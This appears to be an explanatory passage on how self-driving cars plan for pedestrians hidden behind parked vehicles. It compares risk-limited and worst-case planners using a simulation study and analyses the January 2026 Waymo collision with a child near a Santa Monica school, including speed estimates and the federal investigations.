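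This means they adjusted the probability to suit the test, as designers adjust a weight, instead of measuring it on real streets. They used scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which the car hits the pedestrian unless it intervenes. They also added a scene with an obstacle and nobody behind it, so that a car that crawled past every obstacle would do badly. But hidden pedestrians were still far more common in the tests than on an ordinary street, and a planner that used the true frequency with the same collision penalty would drive faster.

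Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, put the probability into a limit instead of a reward. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, and the car must keep its probability of staying safe above 1 − ε. The method works as follows:

1. Before driving, a simulator runs many trials from each combination of position and speed. Pedestrians emerge at random times from behind a truck, and the car holds its speed until it sees one and then brakes. The share of trials without a collision is the safety probability, Ψ.
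2. On the road, the car looks up Ψ for its current position and speed.
3. If Ψ is above 1 − ε, the car drives as it normally would.
4. If Ψ is too low, the car must choose an acceleration that makes it rise, at a rate of at least 0.2 times the shortfall. Among the accelerations that do so, it takes the one closest to its normal choice.

For example, if the target is 0.9 and Ψ is 0.8, Ψ must rise by at least 0.02 per second. In practice, the car slows as it approaches the critical point and accelerates after passing it.

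Wang, Jia and colleagues compared this with a controller that braked whenever there was any risk at all. They ran each for 50 trials in three settings in CARLA:

| Setting | Trip time with a risk limit | Trip time when braking for any risk | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 180 m away at 2 m/s, ε = 10% | 27 s | 55 s | 98% and 100% |
| Start 120 m away at 6 m/s, ε = 5% | 24 s | 31 s | 98% and 98% |
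| Start 60 m away at 2 m/s, ε = 10% | 11 s | 23 s | 100% and 98% |

Each method had two collisions in 150 trials, so the risk limit saved a lot of time with no measured loss of safety. But two in 150 is compatible with a true collision rate from about 0.2% to 5%, too wide a range to rank the methods on safety. The tolerances of 5% and 10% per crossing are also far above anything a city would allow. For a tolerance of one in a million, the simulator would need many millions of trials for each combination of position and speed.

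The guarantee also depends on the simulated pedestrians, who walked at a steady 1 m/s and appeared about every 6 s. It does not cover a child who runs into the road. On a quiet street, where pedestrians appear less often, the same table would slow the car more than its own tolerance requires.

### Planning for the worst case or the probable case

A worst-case planner assumes that somebody is behind every van and will step out at the worst moment. It doesn't need an estimate of how many people are nearby, which designers can rarely measure. An inspector can check the car's behavior with a tape measure and a speed gun. But on a street lined with parked cars, where a person might appear only 5 m ahead, the planner limits the car to about 20 km/h the whole way.

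A worst-case planner also has to limit how fast it assumes a hidden person could emerge. A child on a bicycle might come out at 5 m/s, and a planner that allowed for this at every gap might hardly move. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested a worst-case method that assumed hidden pedestrians move no faster than 1 m/s. It still had collisions, which they attribute to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion.

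A probable-case planner slows down according to how likely a person is to appear. Like a sensible driver, it can pass a van faster on an empty industrial road than outside a school. But its choice of speed is only as good as its estimate of that likelihood, and people step out from behind vans too rarely for data from any one street to give a good estimate.

With a realistic collision penalty, the two approaches often agree. Suppose a van leaves the car 10 m of sight distance. Slowing from 10 to 8.8 m/s for 30 m adds about half a second, and it lets the car stop in time for someone who steps out, instead of hitting them with a 2% risk of death. By the earlier calculation in money, a death is as bad as 2.1 billion seconds of delay. Counting deaths alone, the car should therefore slow down if the chance of someone stepping out at just the wrong moment is above roughly one in 75 million. A probable-case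 planner with that penalty would slow down at nearly any van on a street where people walk.

The approaches differ much more when the collision penalty is small. If a collision counts the same as 1,000 seconds of delay, the car should slow down and lose half a second only when the chance of a collision is above one in 2,000, so it would drive past almost every van at full speed. The argument for a worst-case limit is therefore strongest when nobody has checked the weights.

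### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and from a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and driven north. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed the road quickly, passing between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it.

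NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, gives a slightly different account, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. In both accounts, a tall vehicle hid her. NHTSA also notes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. The NTSB has not said how fast it was going in that zone. According to Waymo's statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the car braked hard and was below 6 mph when it touched the child. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

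These figures allow a rough estimate of how much slower the car would have needed to go. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. From 17 to 6 mph, that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, so over the same braking distance the car could have stopped from

√253 ≈ 16 mph.

On this estimate, a car approaching at 15 mph, the limit in force 12 m earlier, would have stopped before reaching her.

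The estimate is sensitive to rounding. A true approach speed of 16.5 or 17.5 mph would change it to 15.4 or 16.4 mph, and an impact speed well below 6 mph would raise it. The estimate also leaves out the shorter distance a slower car travels before its brakes act. Including this effect raises it to about 16.3 mph, if the reaction time was 0.5 s and the braking 7 m/s².

The girl's movement adds more uncertainty. She came from the car's left and its front right corner hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping. But if the car had been going at a different speed all along, it would have been somewhere else when she ran out, and the encounter might not have happened.

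### What the attentive-driver comparison leaves out

Waymo argued that the collision showed the safety benefit of its cars. In the statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the company said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

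Both drivers in the comparison appear to start at 17 mph in the same place and to differ only in when they brake. If both brake at 7 m/s², an impact at 14 mph means the human braked about 0.3 s later than the car did. That is a plausible difference between a computer and an alert person.

But a driver also chooses how fast to approach, and a human who reacts 0.3 s slower than the car can compensate by driving more slowly. If the car's reaction time was 0.5 s, the girl appeared about 7.4 m ahead of it. For a human with a reaction time of 0.8 s and the same assumed braking, the sight-distance formula gives a maximum speed of 6.0 m/s, or about 13.5 mph. A person driving at 13 mph past a row of tall vehicles outside a school would therefore have stopped in time. Other reasonable assumptions about reaction time and braking give maximum speeds between 13 and 14 mph.

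Nobody has shown that attentive drivers slow to 13 mph on that street at drop-off time. Many probably don't, and researchers could find out by measuring the speeds of passing cars. Without that measurement, the comparison shows that the car reacted faster than a person would have, but not whether a careful person would have needed to react so fast.

The same gap can appear in a training signal. If a developer scores a car only on how well it brakes after someone appears, a car that approaches slowly gets no credit on the many streets where nobody appears, and may lose reward for lack of progress. A developer could score approach speed directly by placing an imaginary child behind every parked vehicle in a recorded drive and calculating the impact speed if that child ran out at the worst moment. Every street with parked cars would then provide evidence about the car's caution without anyone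 being hurt.

Two federal investigations were still open as of the latest reports. When the NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating all aspects of the crash.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Its opening notice focuses on whether the car showed appropriate caution given how close it was to a school at drop-off time and how many children were around, which the attentive-driver comparison leaves out. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact. In written questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, NHTSA asked how the company identifies and maps school zones, how it determines their speed limits, and why it designed the system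 that way. In November, a report in The Straits Times on NHTSA's school-bus query mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but no findings from it.
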